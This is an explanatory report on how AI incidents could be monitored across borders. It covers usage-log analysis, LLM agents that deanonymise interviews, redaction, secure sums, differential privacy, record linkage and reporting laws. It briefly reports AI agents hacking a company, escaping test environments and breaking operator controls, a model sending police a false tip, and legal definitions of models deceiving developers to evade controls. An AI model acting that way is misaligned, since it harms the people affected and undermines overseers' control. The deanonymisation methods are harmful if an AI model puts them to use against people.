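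Databases that share a common format can still differ in which patients and visits they record. *Trends in prescription opioid use in Europe*, a DARWIN EU study, combined British family doctors' records with data from a hospital in Bordeaux and insurance claims from Estonia. A patient who gets painkillers only from a family doctor would be missing from the Bordeaux data. *Regional variation in the potentially inappropriate first-line use of fluoroquinolones in Canada*, a CNODES study of antibiotics, used data that covered all ages in some provinces but only people aged 65 and over in Ontario and Nova Scotia. Analysts can restrict every site to the same ages, but they can't recover visits that a database never recorded.

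The work also depends on people at each site, who have their own jobs and ethics committees. *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* describes a study using 52 databases that took about 18 months from draft protocol to published results, including around ten months of waiting for sites to run the program and send back the output. DARWIN EU's four months is what a standing network can achieve once its partners have prepared their data and tested the programs. A new AI network would probably take closer to 18 months at first.

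The FDA lists the safety questions that Sentinel's main system could not answer, with one or more reasons for each. Excluding questions about unexpected harm in pregnancy, the most common reason between 2022 and 2024 was a lack of structured clinical detail, such as laboratory results, which affected 60 questions. For 43 questions, the available codes could not adequately identify a condition, and for three there were too few patients. In a network this large, more detail about the people already included would usually help more than adding another ten million people.

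Even a network designed around summary results sometimes needs a way to look at individual patients. Eight of the unanswered questions concerned a rare brain infection. Sentinel had a tested method for finding the infection in insurance claims, and about 90% of the cases it identified were real. The FDA still wanted either a review of the medical charts or a method developed specifically for patients with multiple sclerosis, the group at risk. FDA staff can also retrieve individual patients' medical histories when a scan for unknown harms raises an alert. They did this after an alert about the migraine drug erenumab and saw little reason to blame the drug.

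### Usage logs as the nearest equivalent for AI

No country has records of AI use that resemble its health records. The nearest equivalent is developers' logs of what people ask their models and how the models respond. A log could show how many discharge letters version 4.1 drafted, which is the missing denominator, and it might contain the dosing errors. But logs are full of medical details, business plans and private worries, so developers have looked for ways to study them without staff reading them.

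*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups.

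To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Analysts don't need to know what they are looking for, and Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam that looked harmless when each conversation was viewed alone.

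Clio would probably still miss the decimal comma error. It would group thousands of discharge letters together, and the group's description would leave out a few wrong doses. An analyst could ask directly whether the assistant had changed a dose, but would first have to suspect that it might. The model answering the question might also misread decimal commas.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee because the usual mathematical guarantees are difficult to apply to its free-text output. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and found that private details can leak through its layered protections. *URANIA*, by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), describes a Google system that does offer a formal guarantee, through differential privacy. The system did better than a Clio-like one in a simple privacy test. But stronger protection can reduce detail.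 *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a November 2026 study of how people use AI to make images, released all its statistics under differential privacy, and the added noise made it impossible to compare precisely how people worded their requests for different purposes.

### Why a company's logs are not a country's records

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw categories and percentages but no raw conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

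The pilot had some of the same problems as the health networks. Anthropic found it slow and expensive, and its staff reviewed every output by hand before sharing it. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could open the conversations to check. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by refining a question over several weeks. The outside teams had to practise on a public set of conversations instead, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude data.

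The pilot also excluded data from business plans and from companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface, as did the original Clio study. These customers matter most in the hospital's case because its assistant would be such a product. Developers may have good contractual reasons for excluding them, but a monitoring system that followed the same rule would miss software that writes prescriptions, even though it would cover people asking a chatbot about their medicines.

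Even a complete log would usually not record the harm. It could show that the assistant wrote "5 mg", but not that the patient took the tablets and was ill for four days. Sentinel works because an insurer's records often contain both the prescription and the later hospital visit. With AI, different organisations hold the records of the system's output and of the harm that followed, and linking them would raise all the privacy problems again.

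The data holders also have different interests. The insurers in Sentinel don't make the drugs they help to study, whereas an AI developer's logs could contain evidence that its own product is dangerous. Anthropic gave its partners the right to publish inconvenient findings, but it chose the partners, paid for the analyses and could review results for accuracy and confidential information. It altered or removed under 5% of the categories in each study because they described ways around its safeguards. This precaution is reasonable, but someone investigating safeguard failures would want those categories most.

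A developer's logs cover its own customers, whichever country they live in. If a company stores Kenyan users' conversations in Virginia, a ministry in Nairobi cannot run a program on them unless the company agrees or a law compels it to. To compare that company's model with a rival's, the ministry would need a second agreement and a common data model for both companies' logs. The developer of an openly available model may have no logs at all.

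A closer match to Sentinel would be a network of the organisations that use AI. Hospitals could record which model and version was used for each letter, link that to the patient's later treatment, keep the data on their own systems and run shared programs on it. National centres could then exchange the totals. Hospitals would first have to start recording model versions, and vendors would have to tell them whenever a version changed.

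## What experiments show about anonymisation and private computation

A federated network lets hospitals keep their records on site and exchange only totals. But someone had to read the log to find the dropped decimal comma, and if the people who can do that are in another country, some version of the log has to be sent there. Small totals can also identify a patient. Researchers have tested ways of protecting both text and counts, and the methods for counts work much better.

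### Finding people in anonymous text

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together could single out about 87% of Americans (Wen and Li, 2026, *AgentDoxx*). Anyone with a nameless medical file containing those three fields could look for a match in a list with names, such as an electoral roll. In a later case, closer to the hospital's situation, Washington State's hospital discharge data gave the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. News reports were still enough to identify the records of 35 of 81 named patients (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*).

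Free text used to be safer than tables because a person had to read it and follow up the clues. Language models can now do that work. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then ran an automated agent on 33 scientists from the same set of interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them.

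Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so its answers could be checked. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and asked the agent to identify the user. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers warn that these people were much easier to identify than most anonymous users because they had never tried to hide their identities.

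Wen and Li built a larger test with known answers. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, gathered facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had a language model write an imaginary interview with each one. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and tested 15 model set-ups as attackers. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so keeping a log on a computer with no internet connection would not fully protect the people in it. An attacker can also tell which answers to trust, because the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time.

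These rates would probably be far lower for a 71-year-old kidney patient. All 822 people had web pages about them, and Wen and Li say that their figures do not estimate the risk to the general population. When they searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. The people most at risk in an incident report may be the doctor, the software engineer or a patient whose story has appeared in a newspaper.

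### Why narratives and prompts are harder to protect

A national centre knows which coded field holds the patient's age and can change "71" to "over 65" in every record. In a narrative, the identifying detail could be anywhere. For example, "She noticed the dose when she got home from playing the organ at the cathedral" contains no name, date or number, but many people in her town could identify the patient from it.

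Wen and Li measured how much various defences helped, using 143 of their interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had already solved. The starting success rate is therefore high by design.

| Defence | Average success rate of the 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 35.1% |
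| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After ordinary masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The stronger edits could ruin an incident report. A paraphrasing program might change "0,5 mg" to "half a milligram" and erase the only evidence of the bug. False details protect patients, but they would mislead an investigator who did not know which ones were false.

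The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect, but a malicious user would leave it out. It also worked less well than the table suggests, because in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the person's name, its searches had already found it.

Prompts may be even harder to protect, because people often explain their jobs, families and problems to an AI assistant over many messages. Lermen and colleagues tested how small details add up by splitting Reddit users' film discussions into two anonymous profiles per person and trying to match them. They set the system so that 90% of its matches would be right. It matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A full log of an AI agent's work could easily contain ten such details.

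A database that publishes updates has another weakness, because readers can compare each release with the last. If a small country's July file differs from its April file by one record, a neighbour who knows about a recent accident may be able to tell whose record it is. *Privacy-Preserving Anonymity for Periodical Releases of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Event Reporting Data* (Wang and Lin, 2021) studied this threat for drug-reaction reports. *Improved privacy preserving method for periodical SRS publishing* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) reported that existing protections were vulnerable to two kinds of attack on repeated releases.

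### How well automatic redaction works

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has tested redaction on the kind of text an incident system would handle. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find people's names in British reports of drug reactions. Only 71 of the 5,042 test narratives contained a name or initials. The model found 155 of the 179 parts of names and missed at least one part in 13 narratives. An expert judged that what it missed could identify a person directly in one narrative and indirectly in two. The model removed useful clinical information from fewer than 1% of the narratives.

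This is encouraging, but the program looked only for names, and only in English, so it left in dates, places and other identifying details, such as a mention of a cathedral organ. It also needed local examples to work well. When the researchers trained it on American hospital records alone, it found 66% of the parts of names, compared with 87% after they added British reports. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model trained on one set of clinical notes found 39% of the names in another set, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97%.

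Newer general-purpose models can look for many kinds of identifier at once. Palacios and colleagues tested eight of them on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, which contained 5,322 marked identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at balancing the removal of identifiers against keeping other text, and it removed 96.0% of the identifiers. TiDE, a purpose-built tool from Stanford, removed 75.9%, although it ran without the list of patients' details that it normally uses. Sonnet still missed 211 identifiers, about two per note.

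Many of the misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers told the model to look for these categories, such misses fell from 61 to 13. The human annotators had also missed some local terms. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. Published error rates can therefore be wrong in either direction, because the human annotations used to calculate them are incomplete.

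An international office could not expect one redaction program to work equally well in thirty countries. Each national centre would need to list its own abbreviations, test the program on its own reports and have someone read the most sensitive narratives before they left the country. The program would also have to run inside the country, because sending raw notes to a model hosted abroad would itself be an export, even if only to remove the names.

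### Protecting counts of four, five and four

Counts reveal much less than narratives, but the three-country example depended on very small counts of dosing errors, with four in country A, five in B and four in C. Only the combined count produced a flag, with a lower bound of 0.23 for the information component (IC), just above the threshold of zero.

If each country withholds any count below five, a common form of small-cell suppression, the office sees only B's five reports. The lower bound for those is −0.42, so the office no longer detects the signal. Suppression can also fail to protect the countries that use it. If the office later learned from another source that the total was 13, it could subtract B's five and find that A and C had eight together. Since neither withheld count can be more than four, both must be four.

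#### Adding numbers nobody can see

Secure aggregation gives the office the total without revealing each country's count. In a simple version, each pair of countries agrees on a random number from 0 to 99 and keeps it secret from the office. For example, A and B might pick 37, A and C 58, and B and C 81. In each pair, the country that comes earlier in the alphabet adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. If a country's final result falls outside 0 to 99, the country repeatedly adds or subtracts 100 until it fits.

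- A sends 4 + 37 + 58 = 99.
- B sends 5 − 37 + 81 = 49.
- C works out 4 − 58 − 81 = −135 and adds 200, so it sends 65.

The office adds 99, 49 and 65 to get 213 and removes the hundreds, which leaves 13. Each random number cancels out because one country added it and another subtracted it. The office learns nothing about any single country's count beyond what the total implies. A similar sum of the expected counts gives 5.5, so the lower bound is 0.23, the same as if the countries had shared everything.

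The countries still have to trust one another to some extent. If A and C share their counts, they can subtract them from 13 and learn that B had five. The simple version also fails if a message goes missing. Without C's 65, the other two numbers add up to 148, which becomes a meaningless 48. More elaborate protocols can recover from this, but they need more communication. Missing replies are common. According to *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories*, several sites in a large clinical network typically fail to answer even a plain request for a count.

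#### Adding noise

An exact total can still expose someone. If this month's total is 13 and last month's was 12, anyone who knows about one new accident may be able to tell that its victim is in the data. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing any one report can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 at epsilon 1 and about 1.1 at epsilon 0.1, so the protection is much stronger at 0.1.

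For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If each of the three countries adds its own noise at epsilon 1, the standard deviation of the total is

√(3 × 2) ≈ 2.4

The office might therefore receive 11 instead of 13, and the lower bound would drop to about −0.09. If the expected counts are exact, the noise hides the signal about one time in four. The noise can also create a false signal, but in an ordinary year with six reports this would happen only about one time in sixty.

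The countries can reduce the noise by combining the two methods. Each adds only a small share of noise before the secure sum, so the total contains as much noise as one country would have added alone. The standard deviation falls to 1.4, and the signal disappears about one time in nine. However, the protection then depends on every country adding its share.

| Method | What the office receives | Is the combined count flagged? |
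|---|---|---|
| Open counts | 4, 5 and 4 | Yes |
| Suppression below five | 5 from B only | No |
| Secure sum | 13 | Yes |
| Noise in each country, ε = 1 | 13, give or take about 2.4 | About three times in four |
| Secure sum with shared noise, ε = 1 | 13, give or take about 1.4 | About eight times in nine |

Noise would hardly matter if there were 1,300 dosing errors instead of 13. But privacy loss adds up when several results use the same report. In the original example, each country sent four numbers, and a report of a dosing error with the model counted towards all of them. Adding noise to each number at epsilon 1 gives an overall guarantee of only epsilon 4, which means one report can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 55. An office looking for rare failures would probably do best to use secure sums within a small group of national centres, and could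 add noise only to the figures it publishes.

### Trials with real records

Hospitals in Munich and Rome have shown that private computation can work across a border. In *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*, Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024) studied 48 patients, 24 from each hospital, who had received radiotherapy for cancer that had spread to the adrenal glands. They used secure multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes the masked sum. Software split each hospital's data into pieces that were meaningless on their own and distributed them among several servers, which calculated joint results such as averages and medians. The researchers believe this was the first use of the technique in an international clinical study.

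Each calculation the researchers timed took less than a second. The first calculation came 14 months after the initial proposal and required 98 pages of data-protection documents, although the researchers say ordinary data sharing would have needed most of the same steps.

*Federated Epidemic Surveillance* (2023) tests a way to detect disease outbreaks without sharing even the counts. Each data holder checks its own figures for an unusual rise and shares only the p-value, the probability of a rise at least that large by chance. A central team combines the p-values. With Poisson counts, countries A, B and C would send about 0.14, 0.05 and 0.07. None of these is striking alone, but a standard formula called Stouffer's method combines them into about 0.008. Adding the counts directly would give about 0.005, which is only slightly stronger evidence. The secrecy is fairly weak, though, because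 if the office knows that A expected two reports, it can work out from 0.14 that A had four.

There appears to be no published trial in which several countries ran federated or private signal detection on their own adverse-event reports. *PFed-Signal* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It divided 5,868 records from the FDA's public database among simulated data holders, each of which trained a small model on its share. The system then discarded any batch of data whose model differed too much from the average, on the theory that the data were biased, and trained the final model on the remaining data in one place. The study tested data cleaning, and no data had to stay behind a border. In an international system, the cleaning rule could also discard evidence of a real local problem, because the affected country's model would differ from the average too.

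A proper trial would be fairly easy to set up with drug reports. National centres could run secure sums on the reports they have already sent to Uppsala, and researchers could compare the resulting flags with those from VigiBase, where the same reports are stored together unencrypted.

### Matching duplicates without exchanging names

A secure sum counts an event twice if two countries each hold a report of it. For example, the hospital might report the event to the authority in country A while the assistant's vendor reports it to the authority in country B. If two of the 13 reports were duplicates, there would be only 11 real events, too few to raise a flag.

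Encrypted record linkage lets organisations compare names without revealing them. Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, introduced a popular method that tolerates spelling mistakes. The software splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters, so "Maria" becomes ma, ar, ri and ia. It then uses a formula with a secret key to assign each pair a set of positions in a long row of zeros, and changes the zeros at those positions to ones. "Marie" shares three of its four pairs with "Maria", so the two rows look alike. The similarity is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names, which is 6/8, or 0.75. The organisation doing the matching compares the rows and never sees the names or the key.

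In *A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters*, Randall, Wichmann and colleagues (2022) linked 68,955 death records to 5.6 million hospital records in Western Australia in this way, without seeing any names or correct matches. For 99.3% of the death records, the result was identical to ordinary linkage with visible names. Among the rest, ordinary linkage found correct matches that encrypted linkage missed for 383 deaths, and encrypted linkage found correct matches that ordinary linkage missed for 42. Many of the encrypted method's misses came from a mistake in setting up the comparison. Such mistakes are harder to notice when nobody can look at the names.

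How many shared patients a privacy-preserving system finds depends heavily on how strict the matching is. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, tested a commercial tool that matches patient records by comparing coded combinations of personal details, using data from two Los Angeles health systems. At the strictest setting, an estimated 100% of its matches were correct, but it found only 30.6% of the patients the two systems shared. At the loosest setting, 98.7% of its matches were correct and it found 96.8% of shared patients. The 30.6% and 96.8% figures may be too high, because the researchers could count only shared patients whom this tool or an ordinary matching system had found.

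Incident reports would be harder to match than these hospital records, which contained names, birth dates and often addresses. VigiBase no longer holds even patients' initials, as Barrett and colleagues note, so national centres would have to create the codes before removing personal details. In an AI incident, the vendor may not know the patient's name, so the identification number that many systems give each request might be a better basis for matching. If the hospital and the vendor both kept it, they could encode it with the same key and look for an exact match.

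The codes themselves can reveal identities. Eliazar, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies*, exploited codes shared by several people, such as every J. Doe born on the same day. For each code, they listed the birth years and partial ZIP codes of the people sharing it, then searched American voter lists for a group with the same pattern. For commonly used codes, this identified fewer than 1% of people in datasets of under a million but 10% to 20% in a simulated dataset of 250 million. Codes made from a full name, birth date and full ZIP code were practically immune because hardly any two people shared one. Three of the five researchers work for a company that sells data linkage, though they published the weakness as well as the remedy.

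An AI incident database would have far fewer than a million people in it for years, so this attack should be a small risk. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) compared encoding methods under a different attack, in which the attacker had the same data and settings as the people doing the encoding. Bloom filters, the rows of zeros and ones, gave the least privacy. Randall and colleagues recommend releasing Bloom filters only to a trusted third party bound by law and contract.

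### Problems that encryption does not solve

A secure sum is accurate only if countries submit accurate numbers. If country B reported zero dosing errors instead of five, perhaps to protect a national company, the total would be eight and the lower bound −0.71. The calculation would run correctly but show no signal. If the counts were open, someone might question a sudden zero from a country that usually reports several errors. Cryptographic checks can confirm that a number falls within an allowed range, but not that it is true. An international agreement could let inspectors compare a sample of past submissions with the original records, although countries that distrust one another enough to need encryption may not accept inspectors.

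Governments may also want to hide that an incident happened at all. A secure sum conceals which country was affected, but every member that saw a total of one under "AI agent entered a military network" would still know it had happened somewhere. The question itself can also be revealing, because thirty countries asked about passwordless pharmacy orders would learn where to look for a weakness. Differential privacy is a poor fit for such cases because it is designed to make any single report hard to detect, and the most important AI failure of the year might appear in only one report.

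Encrypting or masking data may not reduce legal obligations either. A law firm advised Ballhausen and colleagues to treat their encrypted data as pseudonymised, not anonymised, so the GDPR still applied. They asked patients for the same consent as for ordinary sharing and named the foreign partners on the consent form. Encryption does not exempt records from the American bulk-data rule, and Chinese law might cover even a masked number such as 99.

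Regulators can still accept these methods quickly once the paperwork is done. In the Munich–Rome study, the data-protection officers gave permission four days after the documents were complete. However, both hospitals were under the GDPR, and a Chinese or Russian partner would have needed approval under a different law.

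## What existing AI incident databases and reporting laws collect

Secure sums and encrypted matching are of little use unless countries record AI failures in comparable ways. Three countries can combine their data on dosing errors only if each one collects them, classifies them the same way and knows which model made them. Two public databases already gather AI incidents from around the world, and several governments have started to require reports from developers, but these schemes differ greatly in what they collect.

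### Databases built from news

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Its founder argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no shared record of what went wrong. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before adding it to the database. The editors then describe it in more detail using set vocabularies. One has 70 criteria, mostly about the harm and the people and organisations involved. Another has 18 criteria, which cover the system's goal, its technology and the likely cause of the failure.

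The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically finds incidents and hazards in articles from news outlets the OECD considers reputable. Since the articles are already public, laws on exporting data seldom hinder this. But newspapers are unlikely to report a dosing error involving an AI assistant at a small district hospital, and a journalist who did might not know which model the assistant ran on.

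Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much can be learned from data like these. They used the AI Incident Database, which in October 2025 held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Epidemiologists often have to judge an outbreak from late and incomplete case counts, so the researchers borrowed their approach and tried to place each kind of AI incident in one of six phases:

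- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, though some may have gone unnoticed.
- **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then.
- **Rapid expansion, unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
- **Endemic, unmitigated:** incidents settle at a high rate.
- **Endemic, mitigated:** incidents continue, but precautions have made them less frequent and less severe.
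- **Rare, mitigated:** precautions work well and cases are few and mild.

Most of these definitions depend on a rate, so applying them requires knowing how much people use each technology. Self-driving cars are unusual in having a good measure, because California records the miles they drive in tests and requires companies to report collisions. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. Reports came an average of 170 days after the event, by which time many AI models would be out of date. With 75 incidents in 128 months, chance alone would produce about three months with three or more incidents, so three incidents in one month are weak evidence that anything has changed.

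Deepfake fraud had no equivalent of miles driven. The researchers instead used data from GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers give "stars" to software they like. They counted the stars for eight deepfake programs, giving older ones less weight. Stars may track programmers' interest fairly well, but a fraudster can make thousands of fakes with a program without ever giving it a star.

Abraham and colleagues corrected for reporting delays, use and publicity, but still found that statistical models alone could not adequately determine the phases. They concluded that the models could help experts make useful judgements, but that current incident reports were not enough to calculate the exact likelihood of harm. In their preliminary assessment, self-driving incidents rose and fell repeatedly, whereas deepfake fraud moved into a new phase and stayed there. Readers may miss these caveats.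 Four days after the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

### The OECD's 29 fields

The OECD has also designed a form that companies, governments and members of the public could use to report incidents directly. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal that collects product recalls from 47 jurisdictions. They kept ten because at least three sources used them, and added 19 that supplied other important details. Seven of the 29 are mandatory. The table shows those seven and the main optional fields that could identify someone or help with an investigation.

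| Field | Mandatory? | Whom it may identify |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Anyone the submitter names |
| Description | Yes | Anyone the submitter describes |
| How the AI system was involved | Yes | Usually nobody |
| Submitter's role, email and affiliation | Yes | The submitter and their employer |
| Supporting material | Yes | Anyone who appears in the documents |
| Severity | Yes | Nobody |
| Type of harm | Yes | Nobody |
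| Date and country | No | The patient, in combination with other details |
| Name and version of the system | No | The vendor or developer |
| Organisation that developed or deployed it | No | That organisation |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Usually nobody |

The form has no field for a patient's name, age or hospital number. A hospital could therefore complete nearly all of it without the patient's personal data, if staff kept such details out of the description and attachments. A national centre could delete the submitter's email address before sending the report abroad. The decimal-comma finding fits best under "Steps to reproduce", where one sentence about it could help a foreign tester more than the rest of the form.

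The OECD's mandatory fields are a poor basis for counting incidents, because a report can meet the minimum without naming the AI system, the date or the country. A drug-reaction report, by contrast, is invalid without a suspected medicine. An office with 500 minimal AI reports could count those involving physical harm, but not those involving a particular version of a system or those from the past year. Requiring so little makes sense for patients, who may not know which model wrote a letter and might give up on a longer form. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, which would be sensible for companies and hospitals because they can look up the answers.

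### What companies must report

A law can require a company to report a failure it saw, even if no journalist hears about it. The table compares the main reporting duties with the voluntary process the US government began in October 2026.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Authority in the member state where it happened | No public register of reports |
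| EU AI Act, Article 55: the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public register of reports |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a body such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
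| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Yearly reports from the state |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | A cybersecurity incident above a set severity, including one caused by faulty software | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | The internet regulator, or the sector's authority and the police | No routine publication |
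| US federal process (voluntary) | An AI agent breaking its operator's controls without instruction, or nearly doing so | "Immediately", but no legal deadline | Three federal agencies | Guidance encourages companies to publish |

Article 73 has little effect so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An assistant that only drafts letters would probably not count as high-risk even then. Article 55 already applies, and companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

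California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk (roughly, one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage). The third is a developer losing control of a model that then causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception need not cause any harm, so the law covers some near misses, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Illinois has a similar law with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's, and the Illinois and New York laws both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026)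 reports that none of the known cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met the states' definition.

In China, the reporting duties most likely to apply to an AI failure come from cybersecurity law. Measures in force since November 2025 require companies to report incidents such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. A separate 2023 rule requires generative AI providers to tell the authorities about illegal content they find. Neither would cover an AI error that gave one patient the wrong dose.

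The American definition of a "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and infrastructure security. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The White House task force has used stronger language. In October it warned developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but its first formal meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

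Reporting deadlines in the EU and the American states generally start when the company learns of the incident, so even a short deadline cannot prevent a late report if the company detects the incident late. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it only in late September, so a 15-day deadline would not have expired until October.

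### Whether the recipient may send a report abroad

The AI Act has the clearest provision on sharing information with regulators in other countries. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it lets the European Commission and member states share such information with those regulators where necessary, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. The article also protects what developers report under Article 55. The EU's rule on drug-reaction reports requires exchange, while Article 78 only permits it.

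Article 78's wording could also exclude an international office, because it refers to the regulatory authorities of other countries, and a secretariat in Geneva or Singapore may not count as one. The EU might have to send a confidential report separately to each country that has an arrangement, or give the office only non-confidential information. Transfers of personal data would still need to meet the GDPR's conditions.

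California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list foreign authorities. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a regulator in Japan could not obtain one that way. The regulator could read the yearly summary, but that may contain very little if few incidents meet the definition. To get a report itself, the regulator would probably have to go through the US federal government. New York modelled its law closely on California's, so foreign regulators are unlikely to find it much easier to get reports there.

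China's authorities have no general duty to share incident reports, though a treaty could create one. In the United States, voluntary guidance cannot override the Trade Secrets Act or the rules on classified information. A federal agency could more easily pass on a general warning than a developer's full report.

Developers may therefore carry more information across borders than governments do, as drug companies already do with reports of side effects. A company that operates in both Europe and California may have to report the same event to authorities in both places. An international office could then receive duplicate reports from several authorities, and the OECD's 29 fields do not include a worldwide case number, like the one on drug reports, to link them. The developer could create a number for its first report and use it in all the others.

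### What the duties miss

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the company had to. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding, and the AI Act's definition arguably doesn't cover a break-in without serious harm.

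Covering near misses and internal testing, as GovAI recommends, would bring in more events like this one. The EU does not require independent investigations of incidents, nor does it require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. GovAI's brief also recommends that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, that developers make plans to fix the failures, and that someone check that they carry out those plans.

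GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve. This may be its most useful proposal for learning across borders, because a country can look for an error such as a dropped decimal comma years later, and share what it finds, only if the company has kept the log. Longer storage conflicts with privacy law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. A law could limit the conflict by requiring companies to keep full logs only after an incident and for a fixed period.

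Another recommendation is to make attribution (identifying whose agent did something) more reliable. If a company in Brazil finds an unknown agent in its network, it must identify the developer before it can ask for an explanation.

Openly available models are harder to cover, because the developer may never learn what happened. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to examine. New York's law selects developers by the money and computing power spent on training, and Matias and Zhang argue that these criteria are not enough to judge the danger from agents. They would look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls, and would extend reporting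 to everyone in the supply chain.

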